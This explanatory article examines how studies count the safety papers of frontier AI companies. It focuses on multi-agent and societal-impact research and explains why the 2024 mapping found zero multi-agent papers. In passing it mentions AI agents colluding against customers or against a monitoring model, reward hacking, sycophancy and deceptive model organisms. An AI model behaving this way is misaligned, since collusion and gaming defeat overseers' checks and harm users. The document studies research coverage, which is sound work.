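# Counting the safety papers of frontier AI companies: what the counts show about multi-agent and societal-impact research

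## What do these studies count, and why?

A publication count is a tally of research papers by producer and subject, used as a measure of research effort. Analysts have long made such counts for countries and universities. Since 2024, several researchers have made them for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, above all OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They wanted to know how much of what these companies publish is about safety, meaning the prevention of harm from AI systems, and which harms the companies study. Two subjects are especially hard to count well: the harm that can arise when AI systems interact, and their effects on people and institutions once they are in use.

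Four studies supply the main figures. The 2024 mapping, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams), sorts the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by technical approach. The 2025 comparison, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues), covers research from five companies and six American universities, including research on AI products already on the market. The conference tracker, a 2026 project, used a language model to classify every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The company-website count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), is a blogger's estimate of how much of the work listed on the research pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about safety.

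The method predates these four studies. In 2020 the compilers of the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database (TAI is transformative AI, meaning systems with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution) gathered about 360 formally written items that organisations with a safety focus had produced since 2016, partly so that donors could assess those organisations. They warned that citations measure at best how much people discuss a paper. Their own totals also depended on which kinds of document they included. Across all organisations, technical safety items fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but with blog posts and other web pages added, they rose from 125 to 161. The compilers had limited trust in both trends because their coverage of blogs was haphazard and they could not explain the fall.

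### The five choices

Anyone who counts publications has to decide where to search, which dates to cover, whom to credit for each paper, what qualifies as safety research, and how to sort the papers by subject. An invented paper, "Bargaining Among Language Model Agents", illustrates how much these decisions matter. It has four authors, two at an AI company and two at a university. The abstract describes a risk that AI agents negotiating prices will collude against their human customers. The paper appears only on arXiv.

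arXiv is an open online repository where researchers, mostly in computer science, mathematics and physics, post papers without waiting for peer review. A paper made public in this way is a preprint. Posting there has become normal in AI, so a search of arXiv catches a great deal, including work that reviewers would later turn down. Peer-reviewed conferences are a narrower source. In machine learning they matter more than journals do, and the conference tracker covers three of the best known: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. OpenAlex, which the 2025 comparison relied on, is an open database of records about papers, with their authors, institutions and citations. According to Strauss and colleagues, it includes most arXiv papers, omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites, and has nothing at all from Anthropic. They filled the hole with lists from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites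 and with part of the dataset behind the 2024 mapping.

Delaney and colleagues could find the hypothetical paper because they searched arXiv as well as the companies' sites, and a search of OpenAlex would probably find it too. The conference tracker would miss it because no conference has accepted it, and the company-website count would miss it because the company has not listed it. If the company is Anthropic, OpenAlex can't be used to find the paper either, and the 2025 comparison could include it only if the 2024 mapping had already found it.

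Each count has a sampling window, the span of publication dates that it covers. The 2024 mapping runs from January 2022 to July 2024 and the 2025 comparison from January 2020 to March 2025, so a paper posted in September 2024 is too late for the mapping but falls within the comparison's window. A paper's date can also change. The compilers of the TAI database dated a preprint by its first appearance and redated it once a journal or conference published it, which moved some papers from one year's total to a later one's.

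Then someone has to decide whose paper it is. Delaney and colleagues took a paper as a company's own if the company published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. (In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work.) With a company researcher's name in front, the invented paper counts as one whole paper. With a university researcher's name in front, it counts as nothing, although the same four people did the same work. Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship instead, which credits an organisation with its share of the authors:

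credit = authors at the organisation ÷ all authors = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

The company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations, regardless of author order. The other half goes to the university if it is one of the six in the study, and otherwise is left out of the comparison.

Both rules require knowing where a paper's authors work. In *Identifying AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) had at least one author's affiliation for 98% of papers from top AI conferences but for only 72% of arXiv papers. A count that depends on such records will miss some preprints, and it may miss more from some companies than from others.

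The studies differ most in what they mean by "safety". Delaney and colleagues looked for research into what they call safe AI development, meaning technical work on making AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. They excluded work on reducing the risks of systems already in use. Strauss and colleagues included both pre-deployment research (on a model before release) and post-deployment research (on its behaviour and effects in actual use), as well as work that makes models more reliable. A reader using the narrower definition might well exclude the invented paper because overcharging customers is not a large-scale accident, though the paper easily meets the broader definition.

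However, "Bargaining Among Language Model Agents" may never reach a reader. Delaney and colleagues found candidates on arXiv by searching titles for safety-related terms, and this title contains no obvious one. Strauss and colleagues searched both titles and abstracts for a long list of words, including "risk", and then had a language model check the results. Word searches can miss many relevant papers. When Schoeberl and colleagues tested 104 English terms that analysts had chosen by hand, the terms identified only half of the papers from top AI conferences as AI research. A classifier recognised 81% after being trained on the subject labels that authors and volunteer editors give to arXiv papers. That test covered AI research of any kind. Safety research has a less settled vocabulary, so there is little reason to expect keywords to do better on it.

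The label for the same set of papers can change. When the 2025 comparison appeared in the journal *IEEE Access* as *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), the abstract gave the same number of papers, 1,178, but described them as research on "risk and reliability" instead of "safety and reliability". Other studies separate topics that Strauss and colleagues group together. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers from ten conferences, measures safety and ethics separately, and the conference tracker doesn't count fairness and truthfulness as safety.

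The last step is to sort the papers by subject. The 2024 mapping has eleven categories, the 2025 comparison eight and the conference tracker seventeen. The mapping and the comparison put each paper in only one category. Suppose the invented paper also proposes a test that developers could run to detect collusion. A sorter could reasonably file it under safety evaluations, and the count for research on interacting AI systems would then leave it out. The categories also differ in scope between studies. Delaney and colleagues have one for multi-agent safety. The closest category in the 2025 comparison, "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety", also includes papers about a single AI agent acting on its own.

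### Multi-agent, cooperative and societal

Multi-agent safety is research on risks that arise from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues give the example of rival petrol stations, whose fairly simple pricing algorithms appear to have colluded at drivers' expense. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways such interactions can go wrong: agents with the same goal fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals fail to cooperate (conflict), or agents cooperate where people do not want them to, such as in a market (collusion). Most safety research tries to make a single system reliable or faithful to its owner's wishes. Hammond and colleagues argue that this cannot be enough, because two agents that serve their owners faithfully can still conflict when the owners' interests clash.

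Their report is also a real example of a paper like the invented one. Seven of its 44 authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so fractional authorship would credit the company with about 0.16 of a paper. Counting by first author would give the company no credit, because the first author is at the University of Oxford and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can cooperate. Its founding research agenda, as Delaney and colleagues summarise it, covered cooperation between AI systems, cooperation between AI systems and people, and the use of AI to help people cooperate. DeepMind's Melting Pot, for example, is a set of scenarios that test artificial agents for tendencies such as cooperation. Much of this work is relevant to multi-agent safety, but the researchers do not always present it as safety work, and a tool that helps two people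 reach an agreement may involve only one AI system.

Societal-impact research asks what AI systems do to people, markets and institutions once they are in use. An experiment on whether conversations with a chatbot change voters' opinions would be a clear case. Many other cases are unclear, and Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that no taxonomy of social impacts is widely accepted. Their own review of what developers and outsiders report about AI models covers seven dimensions, including environmental cost, financial cost and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They left out effects such as inequality and loss of trust because these depend on how people use a model. Their boundary therefore includes a paper on the electricity a model consumes but excludes one on its effect on employment. The definition at the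 start of this paragraph would more readily include the employment paper than the electricity paper.

Studies differ on how "societal" research relates to "safety" research. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus (2025) searched more than 100,000 arXiv papers for societal content and treated safety as one societal concern among several, alongside fairness, healthcare and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues instead place societal impacts within one of their eight kinds of safety and reliability research. Two counts of "societal" papers can therefore differ widely even if neither contains a mistake.

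### What the counts are for

Some researchers make these counts with funders in mind. Delaney and colleagues reason that governments and philanthropists who ignore what companies are likely to research may pay for the same work twice. They might do better to fund different approaches, in case the companies' favoured methods fail, so the categories with few papers are the ones that interest them. But funders need to know what companies will do, and a count covers only what they have published. The 2024 mapping therefore pairs its tally with an assessment of the companies' incentives: whether a kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Delaney and colleagues also caution that their paper cannot by itself identify good things to fund. A category may be empty because the idea behind it is poor, and the paper does not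 assess how promising each approach is, whether the research could do harm, or who is well placed to carry it out.

The other purpose is to compare companies, with one another or with universities. The company-website count tested whether the volume of publications supports a ranking common among people who work on AI safety, which puts Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities to support the policy argument that outside researchers need access to data about AI systems in use.

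Different errors matter when comparing companies and when deciding what to fund. A search that missed half of every company's papers would not change how the companies rank, but if it missed the only two papers on a subject, a funder could easily conclude that nobody had worked on it. A ranking becomes unreliable when companies are treated unevenly. The company-website count has this problem because it compares posts on the research blogs of OpenAI and Anthropic with entries in Google DeepMind's much fuller index of papers. Its author calls this the biggest fault of the analysis and, in a cross-post of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, describes the result as an accurate measurement of something only doubtfully related to the real question.

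## How did the 2024 mapping arrive at zero papers on multi-agent safety?

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and judged that none was mainly about multi-agent safety. They did not conclude that the companies had ignored the subject, and their report names several relevant papers by DeepMind researchers that the search missed. How well the zero reflects the companies' research on multi-agent safety depends on why the search missed those papers.

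### The search and the sorting

Delaney and colleagues read existing research agendas and taxonomies of AI safety, consulted experts, and settled on eleven approaches before they counted any papers. If they had instead grouped the papers they found and then named the groups, the mapping would have had no empty category.

Multi-agent safety was one of the eleven. They describe it as covering failed cooperation and collusion, as well as harm that arises only from the combination of several systems. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another in hard-to-predict ways and helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market.

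The 2024 mapping covers three companies, chosen as arguably the leading developers of advanced AI, and lists Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google as other firms that might have qualified. Until April 2023, Google had two AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, which it then merged into Google DeepMind. The mapping covers only DeepMind before the merger and the combined company after it, so it excludes any multi-agent paper that came from Google Brain in 2022.

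The title and first-author rules applied only to the automated arXiv search, which covered papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney and colleagues went through the posts on each company's website by hand, and a paper linked there could have any title and any first author. A paper without such a link needed both a safety-related term in its title and a company researcher as first author. The team then checked each candidate for relevance to safe AI development by reading the title and abstract and, if still in doubt, the rest of the paper.

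Each paper went into the one category that suited it best. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, also assigned categories, but people made the final choice. Delaney explained this in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, had posted a link to the mapping. (The title is short for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published it.)

The rule of one category per paper particularly affects the count for multi-agent safety, because the mapping places some work on interacting AI systems in other categories. Delaney and colleagues treat debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person decides which is right, as a way of enhancing human feedback. The same category includes a paper on "prover-verifier games", in which one model writes solutions and another checks them. Their robustness category includes protection against attacks by other AI systems.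 They also point out that collusion would defeat any safety plan in which one model oversees another, so work on such plans bears fairly directly on multi-agent safety. The zero means that no paper suited multi-agent safety better than it suited some other category. The mapping doesn't give a figure for how many of the 80 papers had some bearing on the subject.

### Two versions of the results

Delaney and colleagues first published their results on 12 September 2024, with 61 papers. A coding error had hidden others that met the criteria, so they published a corrected version on 25 September with 80 papers, a net gain of 19.

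| Category | Aim of the research | Papers, 12 September | Papers, 25 September | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of human preferences in training, even where people struggle to judge a model's output | 21 | 31 | 38.8% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 17 | 19 | 23.8% |
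| Robustness | Keep a system reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Safety evaluations | Test a model for dangerous properties | 7 | 9 | 11.3% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to acquire power or resources | 3 | 3 | 3.8% |
| Honest AI | Make a system's statements match what it has learned | 2 | 3 | 3.8% |
| Safety by design | Build AI that is safe by construction, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 2 | 2.5% |
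| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with flaws such as deceptiveness in order to study them | 1 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Understand and reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Prevent harm even from a model with aims its developer does not want | 0 | 0 | 0% |
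| Total | | 61 | 80 | |

Ten of the 19 additional papers were on human feedback, which was already the largest category, and its share rose from 34% to 39%. Interpretability gained two papers, but its share fell from 28% to 24%. The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. The other seven categories contain 11 in total, so one or two papers can change their order.

For its first two weeks, the mapping showed three empty categories, but unlearning was empty only because of a fault in the code. Multi-agent safety was still at zero after the fix, but this adds little evidence that the original count was right, because the fix did not change the rules that determine which papers are included.

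In September 2025, a year after the correction, the web page where Delaney and colleagues present the report still gave the old counts of 61 papers and eight categories with at least one paper. The corrected report also retains a sentence from the first version that credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although the new total is 19.

### The papers that dropped out

Delaney and colleagues warn that the zero understates the companies' work on multi-agent risks. They cite both papers on Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of test scenarios for artificial agents, and three other works co-written by DeepMind researchers. They say such papers are missing because, for example, the first author was not at DeepMind, DeepMind's website did not link to the paper, or the title had none of the search terms.

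Their example of a title that doesn't suggest safety research is *Melting Pot 2.0*. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 simulated environments and more than 250 test scenarios. Researchers may train their agents in an environment for as long as they like. They then test the agents in the same environment alongside unfamiliar agents, and the score is the average reward of the agents under test. A group that has adapted only to its own members will tend to do badly. In some scenarios the agents under test are in the minority, and the test is whether they can pick up the majority's conventions. A few scenarios are purely competitive or purely cooperative, but in most the agents' interests partly conflict, as when several users share a natural resource.

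The paper appeared on arXiv in November 2022, well within the mapping's window, and its first author worked at DeepMind. The arXiv search missed it only because of its title, but it might also have been excluded at the next step. Agapiou and colleagues present Melting Pot chiefly as a tool for multi-agent research. They want AI capabilities researchers to be able to study social consequences early, instead of leaving them to others until a system is ready for use. They describe a secondary application to AI safety, which is measuring whether agents that join a group reduce the rewards of those already there. Such a reduction would be a sign of harmful side effects. The abstract doesn't mention safety, so a reviewer who had only the title and abstract could reasonably have decided that the paper was about something else.

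*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) raises similar doubts. It is about free-riding, where each agent does better by leaving the work to others but all of them lose if everyone does so. The researchers let their agents see each time one agent had the chance to punish another, and whether it did. From this record each agent learned to predict which behaviour the group would disapprove of, and the researchers built in a motive to punish that behaviour. In two simulated problems, groups of these agents developed shared norms, did less free-riding and earned more per agent. However, a group can also settle on a norm that is worse than the alternatives. The research is clearly relevant to cooperation between AI systems, but it is much less clear whether it counts as research on preventing large-scale accidents.

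Delaney and colleagues' arXiv search would also have excluded the paper by date, even if its title had contained every search term. Vinitsky and colleagues posted it on arXiv in June 2021, half a year before the mapping's window opens, but a journal published it in 2023, and Delaney and colleagues cite the journal version. The first-author rule would not have excluded it, because Vinitsky listed both DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, as affiliations.

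Of the other three works, the first Melting Pot paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, appeared in July 2021, which is too early under any reading of the rules. A September 2022 preprint by Gemp and colleagues and a review of cooperation in multi-agent learning that Du and colleagues posted in December 2023 both fall inside the window.

This leaves four works that the mapping might have included if its search had been more generous: *Melting Pot 2.0*, the Gemp preprint, the Du review and, by its journal date, the paper on social norms. Adding them raises both the number of multi-agent papers and the total:

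4 ÷ (80 + 4) = 4.8%

Multi-agent safety would move from joint last place to fifth of the eleven categories, just ahead of power-seeking and honest AI with three papers each. If only the date of the preprint counts, the paper on social norms drops out again:

3 ÷ (80 + 3) = 3.6%

That would give the three categories the same number of papers. Either way, multi-agent safety would still have far fewer papers than human feedback and interpretability, but it would no longer stand out from the other small categories.

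The recount shows that the zero is sensitive to the inclusion rules, but 4.8% is not a better estimate of the companies' effort. Including any of the four papers means waiving a rule, and a fair count would have to waive it for all eleven categories. To admit *Melting Pot 2.0*, Delaney and colleagues would have to stop filtering by title, which would also admit safety papers with uninformative titles in other categories. To admit a paper with a first author from outside DeepMind, they would have to accept other papers on which company researchers were junior partners. With one extra paper each, power-seeking and honest AI would also have four.

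There is good reason to expect such extra papers. In the discussion below Stein-Perlman's post, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind listed interpretability papers that the search had missed, and Delaney declined to add them because that would be "somewhat ad hoc" and would treat the companies inconsistently. The same objection applies to adding the multi-agent papers. Suppose, for illustration, that the search found half of the papers that deserved a place. The true total would then be 160, and four multi-agent papers would make up 2.5% of it. The share could also be higher than 4.8%, because Delaney and colleagues name these works as examples and do not claim to have looked for every paper on the subject. To find the actual share, someone would have to repeat the whole search with broader rules.

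Delaney and colleagues also note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research relevant to multi-agent safety. They infer that the companies' leaders care more about the subject than the publication record suggests. That may be true of these two people, but their board seats are weak evidence of how many researchers their companies assign to the problem.

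### Why Delaney and colleagues expected little to change

Delaney and colleagues based their forecasts on reputation, regulation and usefulness, the three incentives they had assessed alongside the tally. They left out the personal values of staff and leaders, partly because it is unclear how a general concern about AI risk would lead someone to prefer one research topic over another.

Human feedback is the easiest case to explain, because even a company with no interest in safety has commercial reasons to study it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they rated highly. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful and less likely to insult customers or produce illegal text.

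The 2024 mapping found that two of the three incentives for companies to research multi-agent safety, reputation and regulation, were weak. If a single AI system causes harm, people can trace it to the developer, so a developer that cares about its reputation has a reason to prevent it. When the harm comes from an interaction between several companies' systems, nobody may know whom to blame. The same uncertainty makes effective regulation hard to write, so companies have less reason to do research to comply with it. The third incentive, usefulness, is stronger because customers who let AI agents act for them will want agents that can deal safely with other agents.

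The research can also be hard to organise. To test whether a method makes different companies' systems interact more safely, the companies may have to work together, which could raise antitrust concerns, require extra coordination and put trade secrets at risk. Delaney and colleagues do not consider these obstacles decisive. The law often allows competitors to cooperate when the public benefits, for example in setting standards, and several leading AI companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety cooperation.

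The researchers tentatively predicted that multi-agent safety would become more relevant to the companies as they built systems that act on their own. But they thought the problem of blame would remain, and they did not expect the incentives to shift strongly. They also expected weak incentives in two other small categories, safety by design and model organisms. Safety by design would benefit companies only in the long run. Work on model organisms could alarm the public, prompt new regulation or expose a company to liability by showing that it knew about dangers in its products. Progress on all three might be slow, they wrote, unless governments, charities or universities paid for the work or did it themselves. The first version of the paper said that companies would not become "more incentivized" to do this research. The corrected version says "much more", which is a weaker prediction. Testing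 it requires papers published after July 2024.

The argument about blame is plausible for agents from different developers but weaker for agents from the same one. Delaney and colleagues note that AI systems can be copied exactly, so an agent may interact with "itself". If a company runs thousands of copies of one model and they jointly cause an accident, there is little doubt who is responsible, and the company's reputation is at stake as it would be in any other accident. The forecast therefore fits research on interactions between rival companies' products better than research on a company's own groups of agents.

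Delaney and colleagues may also have applied the incentives inconsistently. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked why research on controlling untrusted AIs was missing from the list of areas likely to progress slowly. That category had no papers either, and companies seem to have less incentive to pursue it than multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues thought that control research would bring little publicity, and that a company might even fear the attention, since the work assumes that its models could have aims it does not want. They knew of no regulation that would encourage the research, and they expected it to make products more useful only by allowing companies to deploy models that would otherwise be too risky. Yet they predicted some growth if outside researchers showed that the approach was promising, because they saw no particular conflict with the companies' interests. One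 could make much the same case for multi-agent safety, so the forecasts seem to differ because of how serious they judged the problem of blame to be.

### Societal impacts were out of scope

The mapping had a category for multi-agent safety but none for societal-impact research. Besides work on systems already in use, Delaney and colleagues excluded technical AI governance and systemic AI safety. Technical AI governance develops tools that help people govern AI, such as ways of making a dangerous model harder to steal. Systemic AI safety tries to reduce risk by changing the setting in which AI systems operate, for example by using AI to strengthen computer networks against attacks that other AI systems might assist.

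Their definition of safety evaluations was similarly narrow, covering tests for large-scale risks, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon. They acknowledge in a footnote the large separate literature that tests models for stereotypes, hate speech and privacy violations. An experiment on whether a chatbot changes people's votes, or a study of how employment changes when firms adopt AI, has no natural place among the eleven categories, so the table doesn't show how many such papers the companies published between 2022 and 2024.

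The mapping's scope also excludes some multi-agent safety research. The algorithms in the flash crash were already trading when the harm occurred. A paper on training trading agents not to set off a crash would be in scope. But a paper on how an exchange could detect dangerous interactions between agents already on its market, or when it should suspend trading, would more likely count as systemic safety or as work on deployed systems. The mapping would then leave it out, even if a company researcher had written it and put "multi-agent safety" in the title.

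## What did the 2025 comparison find about societal risks?

Strauss and colleagues included research on AI products already in use, which the 2024 mapping had left out, and they found little of it. Papers in eight areas they consider high-risk, such as misinformation, persuasion and medicine, made up 4% of the generative-AI papers from five companies and 6% of those from six universities. Both percentages come from a keyword search and are shares of all the generative-AI papers, most of which are not about safety.

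### Choosing and sorting the papers

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "generative model". They also counted all research papers and posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites as generative-AI research, whatever their wording. This gave them a sample of 9,439 papers.

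This filter suits a study of chatbots better than a study of interacting agents. It would probably exclude DeepMind's *Melting Pot 2.0* because the agents in that paper are not language models.

The search for safety research filtered the sample by 23 terms, which removed roughly half of the papers. An OpenAI language model checked the rest and accepted 1,178, of which 383 came from companies and 795 from universities. The 23 terms include general words such as "evaluation", "trust" and "control", but not "persuasion", "misinformation", "cooperation" or "collusion". A paper on collusion between AI agents therefore reached the language model only if its abstract also used one of the general words.

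The model assigned each safety paper to one of eight categories, again from the title and abstract alone.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Measuring what models can do, how they behave and where they fail |
| Alignment | Making models act in line with human values and intentions; includes deception and power-seeking |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models arrive at their outputs |
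| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, privacy violations and misuse by bad actors |
| Ethics and bias | Systematic bias in models and harm to marginalised groups |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and disclosure by companies |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risks from one agent acting on its own or from several interacting |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Societal effects of products on the market, including addictiveness, persuasion and misinformation for commercial gain |

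Only the multi-agent category covers interaction between AI systems. Its description includes coordination problems, emergent behaviour and conflict, but does not name collusion. Strauss and colleagues call agentic safety research "notably absent" from the companies' output but give no exact figure. This absence matches the zero in the 2024 mapping, though it is a little surprising because the category also includes work on single agents. The match is only weak confirmation, because the comparison reused some of the mapping's data for OpenAI and Anthropic, and its filter for language models probably removed much of the Google DeepMind multi-agent work that the mapping had also missed.

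The post-deployment category comes closest to societal-impact research, and companies also published few papers in it. But Strauss and colleagues noticed that the language model had classified several papers on persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them) under alignment and other headings. They ran their separate search for high-risk areas partly to find such papers.

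The testing category, which was one of the companies' two largest along with alignment, also includes some research on deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues asked two more language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, how many of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems after release. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%. This range is rough because both models left many papers unclassified, and Claude assigned most of those it had left to pre-deployment research only "when pushed". Even 15% of such a large category could add considerably to the companies' post-deployment research.

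It is unclear which model did the main sorting, because the paper names o3-mini in one place, GPT-4o mini in another and o4-mini in a third. Strauss and colleagues report no test of the model's labels against human judgement, but their April 2025 working paper links to their code and data, so others could run one.

### From counts to rates

To count papers in the high-risk areas, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative-AI papers, including those the language model had not classified as safety research. The counts use fractional authorship, so a count of six can represent twelve papers on which half the authors were company researchers.

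The universities published more than twice as many generative-AI papers as the companies (3,578 versus 1,527), so the table shows each count as a share of its group's total. The last column gives the percentage of papers in each area, from both groups combined, that the language model accepted as safety research.

| Area | Search terms include | Company papers | University papers | Safety research |
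|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, factual error, coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits, testing standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
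| Behavioural | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward-hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Commercial | advertisements, marketing, hiring, recruiting | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright law, copyrighted material, data attribution | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |
| Total given in the text | | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) | |

Strauss and colleagues emphasise that only 6 company papers deal with behavioural topics, but the universities' 16 papers are the same share of university output. Both groups largely ignored the subject. Their rates for disclosure, commercial matters and copyright are also nearly equal.

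The universities lead clearly on misinformation and medicine, with almost three times the companies' rate, and less clearly on finance. The companies lead on accuracy, at twice the universities' rate. This makes sense because customers dislike hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so research on them improves the product as well as reducing harm.

The size of the gap depends on which of these areas count as societal risks. Medicine and finance are sectors rather than kinds of harm, and several of the universities have medical schools, whose staff write about hospitals and clinicians. Without those two rows, the rate is 3.4% for the companies and 3.7% for the universities. A reader might instead exclude accuracy as ordinary product improvement and keep medicine and finance because mistakes there do so much damage. The rates are then 3.0% for the companies and 5.4%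 for the universities.

The companies' rows add up to about 5,270 citations and the universities' rows to about 5,030, although the universities published three times as many papers in these high-risk areas. The companies published little on these subjects, but the papers they did publish received about 75 citations each on average, close to the average of 78 for all their generative-AI papers.

### What is the 4% a share of?

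The researchers belong to the AI Disclosures Project, a programme of the Social Science Research Council in New York. Their summary for general readers, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), wrongly claims that 96% of the companies' "safety" outputs stop at pre-deployment concerns such as alignment and benchmarking. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers, not only their safety papers, so the other 96% includes every paper on faster training, translation or image generation that doesn't mention one of the high-risk areas.

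The last column of the table allows a rough correction. Multiplying each area's total by its safety percentage gives about 114 safety papers in the high-risk areas, or 16% of the 693 safety papers from both groups after the adjustment for authorship. If the percentages are the same for companies as for universities, the companies published about 32 such papers out of 255, or 12%. These figures count a paper twice if it falls into two areas, and they assume that the percentages apply to the adjusted counts. Still, 12% is three times the share in the summary, and it leaves out safety papers on deployed systems that contain none of the search terms.

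It would be more accurate to say that 4% of the companies' papers mention a high-risk area than that they "tackle" one, as Strauss and colleagues put it. The areas contain roughly 290 papers, and the language model classed about 60% of them as not being safety research. For example, a paper on predicting share prices with a language model would count towards finance even if it never considered what happens when the prediction is wrong.

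### What the search terms catch and miss

Strauss and colleagues report that none of the behavioural papers covers addiction or the risk that people form relationships with AI systems. This is much weaker evidence of neglect than it appears, because their list of behavioural search terms is short. It includes "addictive" but not "addiction" or "manipulation", and it has no terms for companionship, attachment or emotional reliance. The search would have found a paper on people who fall in love with chatbots only if the paper also mentioned a listed topic, such as persuasion.

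Other terms on the list are too broad for a count of societal effects. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended, can be a serious safety problem but need not affect the public. A paper about essay-marking software might use "persuasive" to describe the essays. Broad terms like this may be why the language model accepted only 38% of the behavioural papers as safety research, although it may also have rejected some papers wrongly.

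The search terms for the other areas have similar problems. "Recruiting" matches research on software that screens job applicants, but also any abstract that mentions recruiting participants for an experiment. The medical terms would miss a study of chatbots that give patients bad advice if its abstract didn't mention clinicians, hospitals or health insurance. The misinformation terms do not include "propaganda", "deepfake" or "election".

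The eight areas do not include effects on jobs, wages and the wider economy, or political influence except where it overlaps with persuasion or misinformation. When Strauss and colleagues argue for more research on AI in real-world use, they cite Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude for work. Such reports have no obvious place in the table, and neither does Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but not business customers who build Claude into other products. That objection is reasonable, but Clio is still research on a deployed system.

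The search therefore misses some societal-impact research, which makes the companies' share too low, and includes papers that are not about risk, which makes it too high. Finding out which error is larger would require reading a sample of the papers.

Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies report a model's tests and risks, from the sample. They note that these documents acknowledge the risk of persuasion, but they consider the safeguards inadequate. If a company tests a model for persuasiveness and reports the result only in a system card, the behavioural row does not include that work.

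### Has research on bias moved to the universities?

Researchers who study ethics and bias look for unjustified differences in how a model treats people, for example by race, gender, income or language. Such differences matter when a hospital uses a model to decide who needs treatment first, or a bank uses one to score credit applicants. In their list of core findings, Strauss and colleagues write that only academic researchers now give the subject any attention. In their abstract, they make the milder claim that companies' attention to it has waned.

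The milder claim is safer because part of the decline may be a change of label. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies increasingly treat bias as a feature of a model's personality that developers can shape before release, and less as a statistical problem in the product's decisions. The language model had to assign each paper to a single category, so it could easily have put a paper that takes this view under alignment. The company would then have published a paper on bias without adding to the count for ethics and bias. The decline may also reflect a real loss if companies have stopped measuring how their products treat different groups in practice, but the category totals aren't enough to distinguish that from relabelling.

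### Which companies does the result describe?

Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 generative-AI papers, or 63%, and Microsoft for another 24%. OpenAI and Meta have 64 papers each, and Anthropic has 62. The 4% figure therefore mostly reflects the work of Google and Microsoft. If OpenAI and Anthropic had published no papers in the high-risk areas, or twice the average share, the overall figure would have changed by less than half a percentage point. Strauss and colleagues do not break the areas down by company.

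The name "Google DeepMind" is also misleading here, because Strauss and colleagues combined everything from Google and DeepMind for the whole period, whereas the 2024 mapping left out the rest of Google. This matters for societal risks because Google's product teams work on problems that a research laboratory might never study. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, and two of them describe how Google checks advertisements.

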